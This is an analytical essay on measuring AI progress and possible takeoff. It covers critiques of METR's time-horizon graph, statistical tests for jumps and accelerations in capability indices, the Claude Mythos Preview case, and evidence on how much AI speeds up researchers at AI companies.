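In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the human completion times that METR uses to calculate the time horizon. METR found many of the engineers it timed through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. On problems from METR's own code, its regular engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. If an expert needs one hour for a task that METR counts as five hours, a model that completes it replaces only one hour of that expert's work.

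Witkin also argues that the tasks are unlike real jobs. A program can grade all of them, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with other people. In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resembled real work. METR drew most of its suite from a larger collection in which about a third of the tasks had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

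METR accepts many of these limits. It says its task times probably overestimate how long experts would take in their ordinary jobs, and recommends thinking of the engineers as new hires or freelancers who don't know the code. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original study, wrote in January 2026 that readers often overstate the graph's precision. In his view, the main result is the rate of growth, not the horizon of any one model.

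If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. Witkin replies that the error may grow with task length, because expertise probably saves more time on long projects than on short ones. Kwa answers that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If METR overstated the human times for the longest tasks by a factor of three compared with the shortest, correcting the error would remove 1.6 of the 13 doublings and lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about eight months.

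The same error would matter far more for recent progress. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 16-hour horizon takes only four doublings. If METR overstated the length of 16-hour tasks by a factor of three compared with one-hour tasks, the true number of doublings would be 2.4, and a four-month doubling time would become nearly seven months. Kwa acknowledges the problem and credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that errors in the longer tasks could distort estimates of the acceleration in 2025.

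In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through METR's whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that could change the doubling time. The long-run growth is therefore much better established than either the exact horizons or the size of the recent acceleration.

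### When a benchmark becomes a target

Expectations can affect the measurements too. A famous graph influences investors and gives companies a reason to train for the skills it measures. Scores then rise fastest in those skills, which makes the graph more impressive and may attract more money.

*How to game the METR plot* describes how a company could raise its model's measured horizon by training on the subjects METR tests. In 2025, the best models had horizons of between one and four hours, but METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length, so getting one or two more right would have raised a model's horizon noticeably. METR had published descriptions of the larger collection these tasks came from, which included many cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises, and a company could have bought or generated training material on the same subjects. The post doesn't accuse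 any company of doing this deliberately. AI developers already have commercial reasons to improve at coding and cybersecurity, so their training could favour METR's tasks even if they ignored the graph.

The post also claims that METR's choice of a logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves produce the same trend. He said the growth appears because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. His reply answers the objection about the curve but not the one about targeting, which could be raising the scores.

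Kwa thinks targeting is hard to avoid. If a program can grade a task, companies can use that task for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. To keep a test from overstating real performance, METR would have to design tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies use in training.

The resulting gains are real, but they may not carry over to other work. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing code changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench. In another METR study, time horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. However, METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, so success outside software may often just come later.

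Some of the tasks METR added in November are harder to grade and therefore harder to train for. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement matters for a takeoff because AI researchers have to decide which ideas are worth testing.

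Epoch AI also compared six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

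## How to tell a jump or a faster trend from the old trend

When a new model scores above the level that earlier models led people to expect, the trend may have changed in one of three ways. In a jump, capability rises once and then goes on growing at its old pace. In a bend, the pace changes and stays changed. In a continuously steepening curve, the pace itself keeps rising. Suppose a capability score normally rises by 10 points a year. Each kind of change could then put a model five points ahead of the old trend after six months:

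| Points gained | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Jump of 5 points | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Bend to 20 points a year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Steepening curve (10t + 20t²) | 10 | 30 | 100 |

At six months nobody could tell the three apart from this one score. After two years nobody could confuse them.

A jump, a bend to a faster trend and a steepening curve support different claims about a takeoff. A company that trains one unusually large model may produce a jump, which gives no reason to expect the next model any sooner. A bend would appear if AI had doubled the pace of research once, but a new training method or faster growth in spending could also cause it. Self-sustaining acceleration should produce a steepening curve, but so might spending that grew faster every year. Steepening is the hardest of the three to establish because it may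 come only from the choice of vertical axis.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that uses the history of technology to inform forecasts about AI, has a simple way of stating the size of a jump. It asks how long the old trend would have taken to cover the same distance:

jump in years = (observed level − level predicted by the old trend) / old rate per year

If a measure has been rising by two units a year and an invention raises it 50 units above the trend, the jump equals 25 years of progress at the old rate.

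In 2020 the group published results for nearly 40 trends, including the spans of bridges, the size of ships and the temperatures at which superconductors work. It found ten events, none of them in computing, that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that works at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

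Ten is a lot for so few trends, but the researchers chose trends in which they suspected a jump, so a trend picked at random would be less likely to contain one. Measuring jumps in years also makes them look bigger in slow fields. Before the telegraph, ships carried messages across the Atlantic, and they got faster so gradually that any electrical connection would have equaled many years of progress. AI improves quickly, so even an impressive advance may equal only a few months of progress. The formula is still useful for AI because it converts points on an arbitrary scale into time.

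### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

In its first analysis of the pace of progress, Epoch AI looked for a change in the slope of the trend. It estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in the METR time horizon also sped up, but by only 40%, and Epoch AI dated that change to October 2024.

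The April date is hard to explain if reasoning models caused the faster trend, because OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. A jump in scores could explain the gap. Epoch AI later estimated that scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. If scores also jumped by about three points in September, the steeper line, extended backwards, would meet the old one in April. An analyst who fits two connected lines to such data, without allowing for a jump, will tend to date the change in slope too early.

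In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study that allowed for jumps as well as bends. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write programs that learn to classify unusual data. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is capability and t is time in years:

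| Curve | Formula for y | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break | Straight segments | Constant, or changes once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
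| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a straight line can, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve only to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores of later models. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison until they ran out of data, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI checked predictions over several periods but had decided in advance to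 rely mainly on the six-month errors, a compromise between looking far enough ahead and having enough data.

On every measure except WeirdML, a single straight line since 2023 fit clearly worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. The reasoning split, which has a one-off jump and a second line two to three times as steep, fit best across the other three measures, so Epoch AI found both a jump and a faster trend.

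Cross-validation doesn't remove all the hindsight from this result. The researchers chose their eight curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models were good. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. Epoch AI also says the split is not perfectly clean, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computing time per answer over the same few months.

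### Why the shape of the curve is still uncertain

Several of the steepening curves predicted individual measures about as well as the reasoning split did. To see how close the results were, Epoch AI dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and checked whether a different curve then predicted best. It counted any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. The researchers call this an approximate technique, not a formal test, and say they can't determine a precise growth rate.

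Six months is too short to distinguish between curves that later diverge widely. A straight line that rises by 14 points a year gains 7 points in six months. A curve that starts at the same pace but doubles its pace every two years gains 7.6. After two years, the gains are 28 and 40 points. The six-month difference of 0.6 points is far too small to detect, given that Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, ran from 151.5 to 158.4. The study is therefore good evidence that AI progress sped up after 2023, but it offers almost no evidence on whether progress has kept speeding up since, as it would have to in a takeoff.

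The speed-up may also be limited to fewer kinds of tasks than the measures suggest. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted the scores best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not trained them for these conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

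The three measures that sped up mainly test programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. We don't know whether progress on work that is harder to check sped up as much.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress did not accelerate. He compares the horizons that people infer from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios mostly show that real research is messier than a test, which could be true whether or not progress had accelerated. Naam's comparison of growth is more relevant. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.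 If that continues beyond those four months, it will be good evidence that the bend in the trend is partly a product of the tests.

### How the doubling time changed

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a steady doubling time appears as a straight line. If the doubling time shortens once and then holds steady, the line bends and continues straight at a steeper slope. The line keeps getting steeper only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

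METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, based on models since 2019. For models since 2024 alone, it estimated a doubling every 109 days, or tenfold growth a year. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, and the second estimate dropped to 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year. This change came mostly from re-measuring old models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so show a slightly different trend.

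*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the revision, uses a recent doubling time of about three and a half months and predicts that this pace won't last. Developers could raise their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow as fast as total compute, so the post expects the seven-month doubling time to return in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave models with horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend. Anyone who measured growth only in 2027 would see the old rate and miss the earlier jump.

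Readers of the post noticed that growth in the 80% time horizon may already have slowed. It had sped up with the first reasoning models, but after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the horizon seemed to return to its earlier slope at a higher level. Growth in the 50% horizon did not slow. The two used to move together, so the difference could mean that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. One commenter said that some METR staff thought so too.

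Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. This counts against a marked slowdown but doesn't show that the trend is steepening. Comparing two models can't show whether it is. Going from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours (a working week) takes 1.7 doublings. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon doubled almost three times if the low end is right and shrank if the high end is.

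### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, its models' scores had risen along a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line. For the first time, Anthropic included a test for acceleration in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. It drew one line through its earlier record-setting models and another through its recent ones, then divided the second line's slope by the first's.

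The answer depended on where the second line began. If it started at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it started at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3. In that case, the second line covers only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and its steep slope comes largely from the short time between them.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Its system card measures both models against a trend of 13.6 points a year, fitted to eight Anthropic models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line. By AI Impacts' method, the jump is

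5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years

or about five months. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, less than a month ahead and within the normal scatter.

The simplest reading is that Mythos Preview jumped above the trend because it was a bigger model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also concludes that size lifted it above the trend, and uses the gap between the two models as a rough measure of how much the larger size helped. Anthropic credited human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that AI had not helped much. But the company kept the details of those advances secret, so outsiders cannot check this.

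Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence against a bend in the trend than it looks. Anthropic must have developed it at about the same time as Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview could have done little to speed up the work. Opus 4.7 was also a cheaper kind of model. In April there was no other model as large as Mythos Preview, which a fair test of whether the largest models had moved to a steeper trend would have required.

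Anthropic's slope test counts only models that set a new record, so it could not have counted Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview. This rule makes sense for tracking the best model available. But after an exceptional model, the test leaves out ordinary ones, and the measured acceleration doesn't change until another model beats the record.

### Why other analysts got larger numbers

Todd described Mythos Preview as six months of progress in two, and others wrote that progress was three or four times as fast. These figures sound much more dramatic than a five-month lead, but they come from almost the same data.

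If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend, the old pace would have added about 2.3 points by April. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that, so the total gain was about 8 points, or seven months of progress at the old rate. Todd's estimate of six months is close to this. Only two months had passed, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend, and progress over that period was about 3.6 times as fast as before.

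The last step turns a single jump into a speed, and the result depends heavily on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, its lead would have shrunk from five months to four, but the apparent speed would have fallen from 3.6 times the old pace to 2.4. Todd acknowledges in a footnote that six months of progress in two months becomes six months of progress in three if we wait for a full release. Anyone who extends the higher speed through the rest of the year is assuming that Anthropic will produce such a jump every two months.

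Other estimates were smaller. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and got about 161 for Mythos Preview, which was roughly on trend. Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. Both scales assign 130 to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic used the October 2024 version and Epoch AI used the June one. Part of the disagreement also comes from comparing Mythos Preview with different models. Anthropic had been behind the leaders on the public index, so a model could be far above Anthropic's own trend and still only catch up with the industry's.

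The choice of benchmarks also matters. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, and he would watch it more closely because those skills matter most for speeding up AI research. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is which benchmarks to include. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure the model's ability precisely.

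The jump was clearest in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one score and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. Measurements can correctly show a large jump in one skill and a small one on a general index for the same model.

### Breaks that appear by chance or by selection

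If an analyst tests for a bend at the point where a chart already seems to bend, a false alarm is more likely. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of finding a bend where there is none. If the analyst tries eight dates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

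Anthropic checked for this by recalculating the index as of each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio still held. An upward bend remained, but its size varied widely.

More careful statistics can't make up for having too few models. METR says its error bars have usually run from about half the estimated horizon to twice the estimate, and wider for recent models. If horizons double every three and a half months, an error of a factor of two puts a model three and a half months ahead of the trend or behind it. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because some of the errors affect all models in the same way.

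A chart of record scores can also bend upwards when no company has sped up. Suppose one company's best model scores 140 and improves by 14 points a year, while a rival's scores 137 and improves by 17. After a year both reach 154, and then the rival leads. The record rises by 14 points a year before that date and by 17 afterwards. If every company follows a straight line, a change of leader always makes the record steeper, because a company must be improving faster to overtake.

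In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger uses the records of individual companies to question the latest reports of acceleration. On the public ECI, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. Anthropic's speedup may have come from the same training improvement that sped up OpenAI a year earlier.

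This is a strong reason not to treat Anthropic's bend as a sign of AI feedback merely because it came when coding agents had become useful. AI feedback could still be the cause, since two bends of similar size can have different causes. But if Anthropic only caught up on a training method, its pace should settle at the new level rather than keep rising.

### Release dates and hidden models

Charts of AI progress use release dates, but the research behind a model happens months earlier. Anthropic points out that the slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models. Whatever Mythos Preview contributed to research would show up in later models. A bend in the chart therefore reflects research done months before, and if a company's research sped up yesterday, the chart would not show it yet.

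The delay also varies. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer wait than its other models. A longer wait puts a model at a later date on the chart, where the trend is higher, so the model looks less far ahead than it was when finished. If a company starts releasing its models sooner, its public scores rise faster while the delay is shrinking, which makes its progress look faster than it is.

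More frequent releases have a similar effect. If a company's best internal model improves by one point every month and the company releases a model once a year, the public record is on average six months out of date. Switching to quarterly releases cuts that average to six weeks. Public scores gain an extra four and a half points during the switch, even though the research has not sped up. Epoch AI allowed for this in its April study by also drawing straight lines between releases, so that a cluster of launches would not count as faster progress. Its main conclusions stayed the same.

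Some models never appear on public charts, or appear late. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, so a chart of publicly available models would not have shown it in April. If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, progress on public charts will seem to slow and then jump when they release one.

### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's next two Opus models after April could not confirm or refute a steeper trend among the largest models, because neither set a record. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rated that model no higher overall than Claude Fable 5, by then the company's best generally available model.

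By autumn, METR had estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. A single jump equal to five months of progress would give only about 17 months' progress in that year, so the estimate suggests a faster trend, or at least more than one jump. But a jump in the middle of a period can steepen a fitted line by more than its size would suggest, and the low end of METR's interval would still fit a single jump.

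The public index has moved in the same direction. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than the trend for reasoning models predicted. They caution that this is just one data point. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. At 14 points a year from there, the trend would have reached about 167 by Fable 5.2's release, which puts Fable 5.2 roughly seven points, or six months, ahead. If the fitted line started two points higher, the lead would be about four months.

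Hong reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index later in November. A second developer reaching the same level makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's score was a measurement fluke. Both companies could still have made a jump at about the same time, perhaps because both had larger data centres ready.

The score of an unchanged model can shift by a few points. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 by November, which is equivalent to more than two months of progress. Epoch AI revised its statistical method in between, but the revision moved the stronger models by only about one point on average.

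If the pace has doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, new records should be another seven points above the old trend within six months, which is too much for revisions of this size to explain. An increase of a fifth would add only 1.4 points in the same time, and it would take well over a year to be confident that the pace had changed.

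## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

A bend in a chart of AI capabilities doesn't show whether people or AI systems did the research behind it. AI can have caused the bend only if it first raised the output of the people who build models. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises that output, so a researcher with an uplift of 2 produces twice as much with AI as without it.

Output is hard to define. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Measured by time saved, that is a very large speedup. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that nobody would have done otherwise, so they were presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's salary.

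A large speedup on one kind of task raises a researcher's total output by much less. If coding takes half the working week and AI makes it ten times as fast, the same work takes 55% as long, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. The company as a whole speeds up even less, because its researchers still need computers to run their experiments.

### Two trials with experienced programmers

METR tried to measure uplift with a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They therefore got 84% as much done per hour, which is an uplift of 0.84.

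AI tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but what the programmers believed is still relevant. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after weeks of experience their estimate had barely changed, to 20%. A 20% cut would mean an uplift of 1.25, about one and a half times the real one.

METR's trial is direct evidence that people's reports of how much AI speeds up their work can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. The programmers' expectations are the most likely reason, because their estimates stayed close to their forecasts while the measured times went the other way. Expectations may not be the only reason, since METR randomised the use of AI but not what people expected of it, and work may also seem quicker when it takes less effort.

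A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that ten people from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (an uplift of 1.22), and that 47 new recruits took 4% less (an uplift of 1.04). Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

The people who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part in the trial, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, for a total saving of 24%. If the programmer withholds those two, the measured saving falls to 10%.

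METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, puts the overall speedup at 6%, rising to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI, but it can't account for tasks that nobody submitted.

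This problem gets worse as AI improves, because people lose more by giving it up. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same tasks instead of letting them choose.

### Asking the staff

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI research. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard that would once have taken days but contributes little to the project.

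Respondents estimated that their uplift a year earlier, in March 2025, was about 1.3. METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time, although in a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the lowest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans towards thinking that its staff corrected for the usual exaggeration, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the results of two of these people and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work.

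Anthropic used its early 2026 staff survey in a February risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

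The Opus 4.6 system card describes a survey of 16 people, who estimated their productivity gains at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answer "no" to a question, as many as 17% of the whole staff could still say "yes", compared with 18% if only 15 employees answer. The miscounted answer therefore made little statistical difference, but it suggests that nobody checked the evidence carefully.

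METR also objected that the report overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. By November, METR was less sure how far away such an acceleration was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low but thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

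In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work such as dashboards. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

A fourfold uplift would be extraordinary. On one reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could work four hours for each real one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, has suggested a rough formula for turning such figures into the speed of AI research:

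research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 4 makes research 2.1 times as fast. But in April Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress. The typical employee had therefore overestimated the effect, unless the formula gives researchers too much weight. Anthropic later raised its estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the autumn system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

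### Counting what people produce

Company records can be used to estimate how much AI speeds up work without relying on anyone's memory. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. The range covers only tasks that people chose to give to Claude, so it is better read as an upper limit on how much AI sped up their work overall.

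By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or added to its shared codebase. Before February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. But a share is a poor measure of uplift. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those lines, its share is 80% and the total hasn't changed. Its share is also 80% if the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, but then the total is five times as large. Before these figures came out, Redwood Research argued that even a share of 90% would probably mean an uplift below 2, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

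The amount of code merged per engineer has also grown. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring faster programmers can't explain the whole increase. Their study also points to a limit on how much agent output people have time to read. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced.

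### From eight times the code to twice the output

Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold figure implies an uplift above 2, even if AI helps with nothing but code. Suppose that a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In a standard economic model called Cobb–Douglas, the uplift U is

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, so U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

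This model assumes a particular answer to an important question, which is how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Near zero, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values they are like butter and margarine. Cobb–Douglas sets σ at 1. Kwa tried other values and assumed that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

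| σ | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is higher, researchers spend more time coding, so an eightfold rise in code implies a smaller speedup per hour, but they also get more value from each hour saved. Near σ = 1, the first effect lowers the logarithm of the uplift in proportion to ln M, where M is the factor by which code increased, and the second raises it in proportion to (ln M)²/2. These are equal when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If code had increased a hundredfold, the uplift would depend heavily on σ.

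The result is much more sensitive to β. Since the cube root of 8 is 2, the uplift falls below 2 if researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding. Kwa says that one half is roughly the median of the values people find reasonable for β, and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If half of Anthropic's code is padding, the real increase is fourfold and the uplift is exactly 2. Kwa doubts that much more than half of the code is padding, because code output more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of it.

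Other errors are harder to estimate. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and when Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Researchers may also write code because AI has made it fun, even when they could spend the time better. But if AI made the rest of their work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

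By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.8 times as fast if compute stays the same. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 3.5. So if AI were the only cause of the doubled pace that METR reported in November, the uplift would have to be roughly 3.5.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

These methods all measure effort or activity, but the NanoGPT speedrun measures results. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The third record introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's numbers during training, which the developers of the large Chinese model Kimi K2 later adopted.

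METR classified every record by how original the idea was. Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person, and none contained a deep idea. One agent did find that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. But recent human records were often no deeper, so four examples can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The record list also leaves out failed attempts, what the agents cost to run and how much help they had from people.

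AI could speed up this kind of research a great deal without deep ideas. Shallow and moderately difficult changes account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speedup, and deeper changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. However, many of the easy changes adopted methods that researchers elsewhere had worked hard to develop. One 30% gain came from switching to a newly released software library. Agents that could only make such changes would eventually run out of other people's methods to adopt.

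### The expenditure horizon

The contest had at least 82 records by the time METR published a later study of it, which compared people and agents by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and people do better on larger ones.

Suppose that people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement. An agent finds a 1% improvement for $1,000 and reaches 1.2% after $3,000, but then finds nothing more. People would also reach 1.2% for $3,000, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. Running the agent again won't produce another 1% for $1,000, because it has already found all the improvements it can. METR compares these improvements to apples that hang low enough to pick.

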